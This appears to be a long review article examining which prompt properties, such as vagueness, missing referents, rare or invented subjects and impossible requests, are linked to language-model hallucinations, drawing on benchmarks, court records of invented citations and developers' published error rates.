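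Watson and colleagues describe the evidence as quasi-causal at best. They treat the results for answerability and intention grounding (whether the user's purpose is explicit) only as associations, because few comparable questions lack these features and making an unanswerable question answerable changes what it asks. There were also too few comparable questions to calculate an adjusted estimate for negation, subjective wording or excessive detail.

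The main effects kept their direction when Watson and colleagues repeated the regression with one dataset left out at a time. Some weaker effects depend on the method. For example, a mismatch between the question and its format, such as asking the model to pick an option when there are none, has an odds ratio of 0.94 in the main regression but raises the risky share by 1 to 4 percentage points after adjustment.

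The paper sensibly advises users to add a time, place or entity, state what they want done, and clarify words with several meanings, but the study did not test whether these changes improve the answers. Experiments that compare the same question with and without its referent come closer to testing this. The study covers only English questions and one model, which is now more than two years old.

### An earlier study of style

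Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, had already looked for links between a prompt's style and hallucination. They gave 2,500 tweets about *New York Times* news to 15 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and paid crowd workers to mark invented people, places, numbers and acronyms in the output. They scored the prompts on three scales:

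- Readability was the Flesch score, which falls as sentences and words get longer.
- Formality rose with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and fell with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Concreteness was the average of published ratings for each word, from 1 for abstract words to 5 for things people can see or touch.

More formal and more concrete prompts tended to produce fewer hallucinations. Formality seemed to help mainly with names and places, and concreteness with numbers and acronyms. The results for readability were mixed, but *The Illusionist's Prompt*, a 2025 paper on adversarial wording, cites this study and another for the claim that all three qualities tend to improve factual accuracy.

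Rawte and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it supports only a weak conclusion. They present the comparisons in charts, without giving error rates or adjusting for the subject of the tweet. They report a total of 36,910 hallucinated sentences, but their four categories add up to 36,400. They also do not report how many sentences the workers checked.

Concreteness is also a poor measure of vagueness. "Tell me about a dog" uses a concrete noun but is vague, while a question about the date of the Equality Act 2010 is specific even though "equality" is abstract.

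Their example has a similar problem. When asked who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party, a model answered that they were British-owned. The improved prompt asks which American merchant owned the ship *Dartmouth*, and the model answers Francis Rotch. This prompt is more specific, but it also states that the owner was American, which the model had got wrong.

### Impossible programming requests

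Researchers can make a cleaner comparison with programming requests, because they can write one that has no correct solution and then change it slightly so that it does. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible requests and 91 solvable controls, and gave them to 17 openly available models. Some requests ask for something a theorem rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others refer to something plausible that doesn't exist, such as "express-fastrouter", an invented package for npm, the public collection of JavaScript software. A third group includes misspelled package names and classic problems with a changed condition.

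The models produced ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. The remaining 15% received a grounded answer, such as one that corrected a misspelled name. Dasu and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination even if the model warned that the task might be impossible before writing the code. On the controls, the models hallucinated in 5% of replies and wrongly refused one of 1,547 requests.

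The prompt predicted the outcome better than the model did, accounting for 34% of the variance in outcomes compared with 15% for the model. Chance probably contributes to the 34%, because with only 17 replies per prompt, differences between prompts would account for about 6% of the variance even if every prompt were equally hard. Both shares would also change with a different set of prompts or models. Still, some prompts were much harder than others. All 17 models hallucinated on 11 prompts, at least 16 did on 33, and none did on 10.

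| Type of request | Hallucination rate, all models |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent npm package | 94% |
| Nonexistent Rust package | 87% |
| Nonexistent C header file | 76% |
| Nonexistent Go or Python module | 63% |
| Nonexistent Java interface | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |
| Classic problem with a changed condition | 5% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. The four smallest models, with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), hallucinated on 84% of these requests, compared with 32% for the five largest. The gap was smaller for nonexistent packages and other plausible inventions, at 88% and 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

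A lack of relevant training text would explain this difference. Textbooks repeat the famous impossibility results, so a larger model can learn them, but no page mentions that a package called "express-fastrouter" was never published. This doesn't explain the gap between JavaScript and Java, since invented names are equally absent from the training text for both languages.

The 5% rate for altered classics is surprisingly low if overwhelming associations with the original puzzles cause errors on changed ones. One such request asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, but only among runs of even length, and it puts "EVEN" in capitals, which makes the change hard to miss. The grading also looked for ungrounded content rather than bugs, so a flawed attempt at the right problem might not count as a hallucination.

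Dasu and colleagues also tested the requests with ten different opening phrases. Requests framed as a task for internal documentation had a hallucination rate of 64%, compared with 44% for those framed as a quick question and 43% for those framed as coming from someone learning the language. Requests that applied pressure fell in between, at 52% for those with a deadline and 56% for those from a technical lead. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models comply more readily when a task sounds like approved, routine work than when it sounds like an open question.

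The gap between the documentation frame and the two question frames was 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 34. Each request appeared in only one frame, so this compares different requests. A real effect is plausible, because the assignment was close to random and the frames stayed in the same order after adjustment for the type of request. But only 23 requests had the documentation frame, so a few hard ones could have raised its rate. Putting every request in all ten frames would give a much better estimate. If the effect is real, a lack of training text about the subject can't explain it, because changing the opening phrase doesn't change the subject.

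The rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems, which the study did not include. Dasu and colleagues also took only one reply per prompt. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 replies, so grading errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between misspelled and invented packages.

### Court filings with invented citations

Court decisions record false answers from language models that people relied on in disputes. The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin collects these decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. One early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer using ChatGPT cited ten invented decisions.

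The database held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin had identified 1,398 cases by May 2026, and the total was 2,184 by October, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

A separate Canadian count shows the same trend. Law360 Canada published an analysis of 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 that flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases. Seven of the decisions came in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of the 111, so not every fictitious citation has a confirmed link to a language model.

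Charlotin records who used the AI, which tool, if known, and what kind of error resulted. Of the 50 most recent entries in a copy from May 2026, 40 involve invented case law. Others involve false quotations or misdescribed cases. People representing themselves account for 28 entries and lawyers for 18. Only four entries name a possible tool, and three of those name legal research products rather than general chatbots.

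The entries don't include the prompts. Someone may have asked for a whole brief and received the citations as part of it, or may have asked for a case supporting a particular argument. If no such case existed, the second request contained a false premise. The records show that requests for legal writing can lead to invented references, but not which property of the request was responsible. Controlled experiments on references are better suited to identifying that property.

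The records also can't give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If courts caught invented citations in 700 of 100,000 such filings one year and 2,100 of a million the next, the number of cases would triple while the rate fell from 0.7% to 0.21%. Cases can also rise because judges are checking more carefully or Charlotin is finding more decisions. He limits the database to cases where a court found or implied reliance on hallucinated material, with some exceptions for unconfirmed AI use, so errors that nobody noticed are missing.

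The same gap prevents comparisons between kinds of request. Invented cases dominate the database, but they are also easier to catch. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to spot a misleading summary of it. Showing that requests for citations are riskier than requests for summaries would require the number of requests of each kind and an equally reliable way to catch errors in both.

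Tests with a fixed set of questions can produce a hallucination rate because the total number of questions is known. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those rates show how often the tools hallucinated on the test questions, which may be harder or easier than the questions lawyers usually ask.

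### Developers' error rates on production traffic

AI companies can see what users ask and how many requests they make, so they can calculate rates for real use. OpenAI published such figures for GPT-5 and earlier models, using ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
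| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-4o averaged 6.8 correct claims per reply with a 12.9% error rate, which implies about one incorrect claim per reply. Only about a fifth of its replies contained a major incorrect claim, so many of the errors must have been minor, or several must have occurred in the same reply. The figures combine all kinds of request, so we can't tell from them whether vague prompts or requests for exact facts produced more errors.

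Rates from different tests are also hard to compare. The news site AIgazine reported figures from OpenAI's later evaluation for GPT-5.2, which used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. In that test, GPT-5 thinking made incorrect claims 1.1% of the time, but 7.3% of its replies contained at least one major error. Compared with the earlier chart, the first rate was about 75% lower and the second about 50% higher. The model had the same name in both, so the prompts or the grading may explain the difference.

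OpenAI's more recent comparisons focus partly on difficult conversations. TechYes reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI also said the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often users still receive false answers. A 50% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

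Flagged conversations are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate the missing rate. They include only errors that someone noticed and reported, and users are more likely to notice a mistake about their own employer than one about a minor botanist. A new model may also look better on these conversations because they were drawn from an older model's failures.

The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise covers cases that users flagged. For disallowed content, such as harassment, the same document does estimate rates. OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and counted the violations, estimating about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI could compare hallucination rates across different kinds of real prompts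 by applying this method to false claims and labelling each request for vagueness, obscurity and the other properties.

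## Experiments with vague questions

A question can be vague in at least three ways. It can have a missing referent, as in "When did he land on the moon?", where "he" is unidentified. It can contain an ambiguous phrase, as in "Tell me about the source of Nile", which could refer to the river's origin or a board game. Or it can be clearly worded but leave out a purpose or constraint, as in "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", which doesn't include what she likes. All three examples come from *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about 12,000 clear and ambiguous questions.

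A model can answer a vague question wrongly even if it is usually accurate on the subject. Suppose a question has three readings, each with a different answer, and users intend them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the model is right 80% of the time on any given reading and always answers the most likely one, users get the answer they wanted 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. Of the other 60%, 50 percentage points come from answering the wrong reading and 10 from answering the right reading incorrectly. Asking users which reading they meant would raise the success rate to 80%.

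The model could also answer all three readings. The user would then get the right answer to the intended question 80% of the time. But if the errors are independent, the reply would contain at least one false claim 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

### Removing the referent

Watson and colleagues found more wrong answers among unspecific questions, but they compared different questions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the same question. They took 142 factual questions from existing tests, wrote a second version of each without its main referent, and graded both versions against the same answer key. For example, a question asking which tribe had Geronimo as a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They tested five openly available models on both versions: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

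| Outcome | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request or other abstention | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Removing the referent made wrong answers slightly less common among all replies but more common among attempted answers, because the models attempted far fewer questions. Five models each received 142 questions in a full form and a vague form, which produced 710 replies per form. The models attempted an answer in 698 replies to the full questions, and 273 of those answers (39%) were wrong. They attempted an answer in only 471 replies to the vague questions, and 245 (52%) were wrong. The number of right answers fell from 425 to 226.

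The higher selective risk is unlikely to be due to the models attempting a harder set of questions once the referent was missing, because errors also rose among questions that a model answered in both forms. In the 469 such cases, the model was right only on the full form in 97 and right only on the vague form in 20. The error rate in these cases was therefore about 16 percentage points higher on the vague form, slightly more than the 13-point increase in the table.

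Sadi and colleagues report two odds ratios for this effect, 1.69 and 4.12. The smaller one compares the overall error rates. The larger one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.76 to 6.14, comes from a regression that estimates the effect for a given question and model. They differ because some questions are so easy or so hard that even a large change in the odds hardly changes the error rate. For instance, multiplying the odds of an error by four raises a 2% error rate to 8%, a 50% rate to 80%, and a 98% rate to 99.5%. Their average rises only from 50% to 62%, an odds ratio of about 1.7.

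The effect also varied between models. Selective risk rose 18 points for Gemma 3 27B, from 41.7% to 60.0%, but 3 points for Nemotron 3 Super, from 40.7% to 43.5%. All five models abstained at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%.

A lack of training text can't easily explain the 97 cases in which a model answered only the full question correctly, because the model could evidently produce the answer. It lacked information about what the user meant. Very common training text might still affect whom or what a model assumes the user means, for example if it picks the most famous chief. The study did not test this and makes no claims about mechanisms.

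The results for specialist subjects also suggest that vagueness and lack of knowledge are separate problems. Models got 57.4% of attempted specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones, but removing the referent multiplied the odds of an error by about the same amount in both groups. With only 142 questions, the study could have missed a moderate difference in this effect between the groups. The specialist group is also an imperfect measure of rarity, because 34 of its 64 questions come from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common misconceptions.

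### Problems with the labels and the questions

The clarification rate depends on a late correction to the data. The two raters had agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored for correctness, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Before the final analysis, Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI system and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to vague questions. They account for all but one of the 239 abstentions in the final count for vague questions, and the remaining one was a reply that ran out of space. If all 238 had still been counted as wrong, the share of wrong answers to vague questions would have been 68% instead of 34.5%.

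The correction seems right, since a reply that asks which chief the user means doesn't state anything false. Sadi and colleagues published every relabelled reply with its original label, so others can check the changes.

Fourteen of the questions were faulty. They referred to multiple-choice options that the prompt didn't include, so even the full versions were unanswerable. Without them, selective risk rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, which is a slightly larger increase. Other limitations are harder to correct for:

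- The vague versions differ in how much they leave out. Some still narrow the answer considerably, which helps explain how models got nearly a third of them right.
- The raters could see from the wording which form of a question they were scoring, and both raters scored only 600 of the study's 5,620 replies.
- The instructions told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking.
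- The study used only English prompts, no commercial models, and the lowest reasoning setting available.

The questions are also artificial. Someone who types "this chief" into a chatbot has probably just mentioned him or pasted a passage about him. The experiment measures how models respond when that context is missing, but not how often users leave it out.

### Guesses that sound like answers

A guess does less harm if the user can tell it is a guess, so Sadi and colleagues recorded whether each answer contained a hedge, such as "I think" or "might". Most wrong answers (75.3%) contained no hedge. Hedges were more common in wrong answers to vague questions (27.3%) than in wrong answers to full questions (22.3%), but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

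Hedging was a weak sign of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so most answers of both kinds had no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, a reader who picked the hedged one as wrong, and guessed when both or neither were hedged, would be correct about 57% of the time.

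A model could also have told the user what it was assuming, for example, "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache." Only 27 of the 471 attempts to answer vague questions (5.7%) stated who or what the model assumed the question was about, or mentioned the missing context. This count comes from a search for particular wording, so it may be a little low.

The raters counted answers that used words like "likely" and "generally" as unhedged, so some of the unhedged answers did contain a mild warning. The raters also agreed only moderately at first, then perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the main finding that models rarely marked their guesses clearly.

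### How often models ask

In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues asked five models to classify questions as ambiguous or not. The best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than the 50% or so expected from guessing. Several smaller models classified most questions as ambiguous, including clear ones. Human judges found only about half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's clarifying questions helpful. The unhelpful ones were often about the wrong thing when the original question lacked a detail such as a time or place.

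Some later models could recognise ambiguity a little better, but they rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions. One ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Without supporting documents, the models asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Most models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

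When Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. This partly supports their conclusion that models can recognise ambiguity without showing it, but the models also judged many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the unambiguous ones. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would therefore annoy many users who had asked a clear question.

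The most extensive test on questions with missing facts is *AbstentionBench*, in which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention. In one, a user gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Others are maths problems with everything removed except the final question. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

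Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. A general instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

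Tests of newer models mostly use agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. These tests measure failed tasks more than false statements, but they also show how often models ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 paper, gave each of three models 100 underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

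*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks such as setting access permissions for a folder. Each model was run with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. Agents asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of underspecified runs with three of the harnesses and in 27% with the fourth, so how often a model asks depends partly on its harness.

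Success also depended on what was missing from the instructions. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions but only 12.5% when the goal was missing. *AM-Bench* estimates that answering the agents' questions would have raised success without the goal to 36.6%. When a restriction was missing, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs but broke the unstated rule every time they finished, so none of the runs succeeded. Answering their questions would have raised success to only 3.2%. Agents seldom asked about permissions, perhaps because nothing in the task seemed to be missing.

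*InteractComp* (2025) tests agents on 210 ambiguous search questions that they can resolve only by asking the user. Over 15 months, models' search performance rose sevenfold, but their ability to resolve ambiguity by asking hardly changed.

### Reasonable answers marked wrong

The answer key for "Of which tribe was this chief?" is about Geronimo. If a model replies that Sitting Bull was a Hunkpapa Lakota, its answer is true but doesn't match the key. Some apparent hallucinations on vague questions may therefore be true answers to a different reading of the question.

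Examples from Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) show that a model's answer to a vague question can be reasonable even when it differs from the answer key. The title of their paper, *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, is a question from a widely used dataset. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the answer key lists Manchester City. In English football, the Championship is the second division, and Manchester City were in the top division when the dataset came out in 2019. Another question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner, but the key lists Mendelssohn. Both wrote famous wedding music, but "Here Comes the Bride" is Wagner's, so the model's answer was at least as good as the key's.

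Su and Cardie give a rough idea of how much this matters. GPT-4.1 answered 68.7% of their unambiguous questions correctly and 53.2% of the ambiguous ones. When the answer to any listed reading counted as correct, its score on the ambiguous questions rose to 63.5%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. However, the paper also describes this lenient rule as getting at least one of the clearer rewrites of a question right. If they calculated the score that way, it doesn't measure how many reasonable answers the stricter scoring rejected.

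The objection is therefore strongest for ambiguous names and phrases, where several answers may be true. It is much weaker when a model invents a number to complete a maths problem, because no reading of the question supports that number. Questions with missing referents fall in between. A bare reply of "Lakota" presents a guess about what the user meant as a fact, though it isn't false about any particular person. Whether or not it counts as a hallucination, a user asking about Geronimo would form a false belief.

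### What rewriting can prevent

Huang and colleagues tested whether clearer wording improves answers. They first used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to label 3,824 questions from four datasets as specific or underspecified. It labelled 16% of the questions in TriviaQA and 53% of those in FRAMES as underspecified. These shares are rough, since the model correctly labelled only 77% of a set of questions checked by an expert.

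They then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the underspecified questions. Without access to documents, each model answered the questions the other had rewritten. A language model graded how closely the answers agreed with the answer key, and the table shows the results.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
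| Natural Questions | 58.0% | 73.4% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
| HotpotQA | 42.2% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% | 92.8% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 27.2% | 51.5% | 42.0% | 54.6% |

Every score rose. Scores on a second measure, based on shared words, also rose, except that Gemini's fell by 1.6 points on TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that rewriting helps less on TriviaQA because quiz questions already contain enough information.

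These gains are an upper bound, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because the rewriting model was given the correct answer. It could choose the reading of the question that fit that answer and add details that pointed to it. The rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, so the models probably weren't just copying, but the rewrites could still have hinted at the answers in other words.

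Rewriting can also make a question easier in ways unrelated to vagueness. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier labeled it underspecified because historians disagree about the disease. A rewrite that named typhoid would remove the ambiguity, but the model would no longer have to identify Liszt and find out how his father died. The experiment did not include rewrites of specific questions, which would have shown how much a rewriter with access to the answer can help when nothing is vague.

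A fairer test of clarity is to rewrite each ambiguous question once for every reading. Su and Cardie used 2,460 such rewrites, about four per question. The ten models did slightly worse on them, averaging 42.8% without supporting documents, compared with 46.2% on the originals. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored higher on the rewrites, by about two points each. One likely reason for the lower scores is that the rewrites include obscure readings as well as famous ones. A question about the 1999 film of *Annie* is clear, but a model may have learned less about that cast than about the 1982 one.

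The rewriting experiments give users a reason to add the name, date or place they have in mind, though the benefit will probably be smaller than in the table. They don't show that software can add these details automatically. A rewriter that doesn't know what the user meant has to guess, and in the three-readings example even the best guess would match the user's meaning only half the time.

Models can instead be trained to ask clarifying questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when such a question is worthwhile. It asked one for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions combined, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. In the remaining cases, it either asked unnecessarily or went ahead without information it needed.

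## Rare and invented subjects: corpus counts and experiments

Even a precise question can get a false answer if the training text hardly mentions its subject. The singleton bound predicts such errors only as an average over many questions. To see how accuracy varies by subject, researchers have to count how often the training text mentions each one, which they can do only if the developers publish the text.

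### Counting the documents behind an answer

In an influential early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Software first matched names in the text to encyclopedia entries, so that different names for Dante counted as one person. Matching the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

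They then compared the counts with accuracy on closed-book questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. On average, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Each prompt began with four example questions, all of them answered, so most of the remaining replies were probably false answers rather than abstentions.

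The counts are rough: when Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention both entities still predicted accuracy better than counting documents that mention one. Among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning either entity alone no longer predicted accuracy. A question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life may therefore be as hard for a model as one about an obscure person.

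Questions about rare facts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to rarity. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest documents in the corpus. But the annotators could see the relevant passage, so this shows only that the questions weren't confusing to read.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for 100 questions in each frequency band, and trained a new model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, which the original model mostly got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model also had less training overall. Comparing the two models on questions whose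 documents were not deleted would have shown how much of the drop came from the reduced training.

### Popular subjects and easy guesses

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used Wikipedia page views instead of document counts to measure a subject's popularity, partly because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 types of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Models generally answered more accurately about more popular subjects. This correlation was stronger in larger models, at about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

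Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and the best GPT-3 model answered 19%. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Both studies tested models from 2022 or earlier, so the scores and the estimate don't describe current systems.

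The effect of rarity depends on the type of fact. Models often named the right country for an obscure subject, apparently because they could guess it from the subject's name. For colours, they tended to pick a common answer such as red. Popularity made little difference on questions about countries but a large difference on questions about directors, which are hard to guess. A test with many guessable questions will therefore understate the effect of rarity.

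Bang and colleagues examined what happens when a model can decline to answer, which neither of the previous two studies shows. They asked 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia pages and estimated how well known each subject was from the number and closeness of links between pages. GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions and got 45% of its attempts wrong, while Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of its attempts wrong. On the most obscure pages, GPT-4o's error rate on the questions it attempted rose, while Llama's stayed fairly steady because it declined more often.

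### Searching the training text directly

Newer studies use models with public training data, such as the OLMo family, and search tools such as Infini-gram, which counts exact word sequences in trillions of tokens. *LMEnt* (2025) groups about 4.3 million entities by how often they appear in a smaller corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. About 74% appear ten times or fewer, and only 0.3% appear more than 1,000 times.

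*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports the earlier curve. It reports that OLMo's chance of answering correctly rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, a pattern that appeared early in training.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice questions based on OLMo 2's training text with questions about events after March 2025, which the text could not cover. The 32-billion-parameter version correctly answered 80% to 83% of the first group and about 44% of the second. The paper acknowledges that its method exaggerates the gap, because the researchers removed any question about later events that one of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly, without seeing the options, even once in 11 tries.

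They also asked the models to judge their own answers. The results only weakly support their conclusion that models do this reliably on material they have seen. On academic material, the largest model's judgments were right 84% of the time, but 83% of its answers were correct, so it could have scored about as well by approving every answer. On later events, its judgments were right 53% to 55% of the time.

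Three studies found that frequency counts predicted little or gave unstable results:

- *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models invent more codes for rarer medical concepts. The correlation was −0.04, which explains less than 0.2% of the variation. But the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not training text. A condition can be common in hospitals even if its numeric code hardly ever appears online.
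- *MemoReason* (2026) measured how much worse a model answered questions about a document when invented names replaced the real ones. The real names' frequency in the training text did not clearly predict the drop (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). The model had the document in front of it, however, so it had less need of its memory.
- *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that Infini-gram counts for academic papers changed dramatically with the wording of the search, and called them unreliable as a measure of how common a paper is.

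The unstable counts are the most serious of the three problems, because an exact-string search misses every other way of writing the same thing. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) includes alternative names when it counts sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. Noisy counts usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so they are unlikely to have produced the steep curves in the other studies.

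### An unusual word is not a rare entity

Watson and colleagues found an odds ratio of only 1.10 for rare words, which doesn't contradict these results because it concerns the rarity of words, not of the entities they name. "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" is much less common than "Pelé", yet both names refer to the same footballer.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking for the same fact under different names. They took the alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They tested 13 models on 14,672 facts.

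In a preliminary test on PopQA questions, changing the subject's name changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly in 23.7% of pairs. The model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Differences in punctuation or accents had less effect than pseudonyms and abbreviations. Sometimes the less standard name worked better. The model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro, but the right one when the question called him Pepillo II.

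Nishida and colleagues found that how often an entity appears under all its names often helped predict accuracy, even after they controlled for how often the particular name appears. Training text about Pelé can therefore help a model answer a question that uses his full name, though not always. Rare vocabulary is a poor guide to risk, but users may still get better answers by using the name they have seen most often.

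### Building subjects that don't exist

The rarest subjects are those that never appear in the training text. *PhantomBench* can test this case on a large scale because any substantive answer about its invented terms and names counts as a hallucination. It contains 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of things such as conferences, elections and festivals. Nearly half of the 62,411 items are medical terms.

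Jung and Gonen made the terms by replacing about half the words in a real term with other real words or blends of two words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then used it to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made names such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human" by joining a common pattern to a more specific phrase from the same category.

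They then searched for each item in Dolma, an open corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, using four styles of capitalisation, and discarded every item with an exact match. The remaining items are unlikely to be established terms, but some could be, because the corpus ends in 2023 and a real term may be missing from it or spelled differently.

The search also can't confirm that an item is absent from every tested model's training text, because only one of the 21 models, OLMo-7B, was trained on this version of Dolma. By contrast, *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checks a sample of invented names against the Pile, the only training text for the Pythia models it tests, and finds that the names rarely occur there.

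Two English speakers rated a sample of the *PhantomBench* items and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. They found the invented names plausible too, but less specific. Some of the names are clumsy, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", and a model might reject these because of the odd wording rather than because it detects that it lacks information about them.

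A bigger problem is that some of the terms have a reasonable meaning. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could work out what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean. A reply passes if it breaks a term into parts and guesses at the meaning without claiming to know the term. But a model that defined levamisole dermatitis as a skin reaction to levamisole would count as hallucinating, even though its answer might be sensible.

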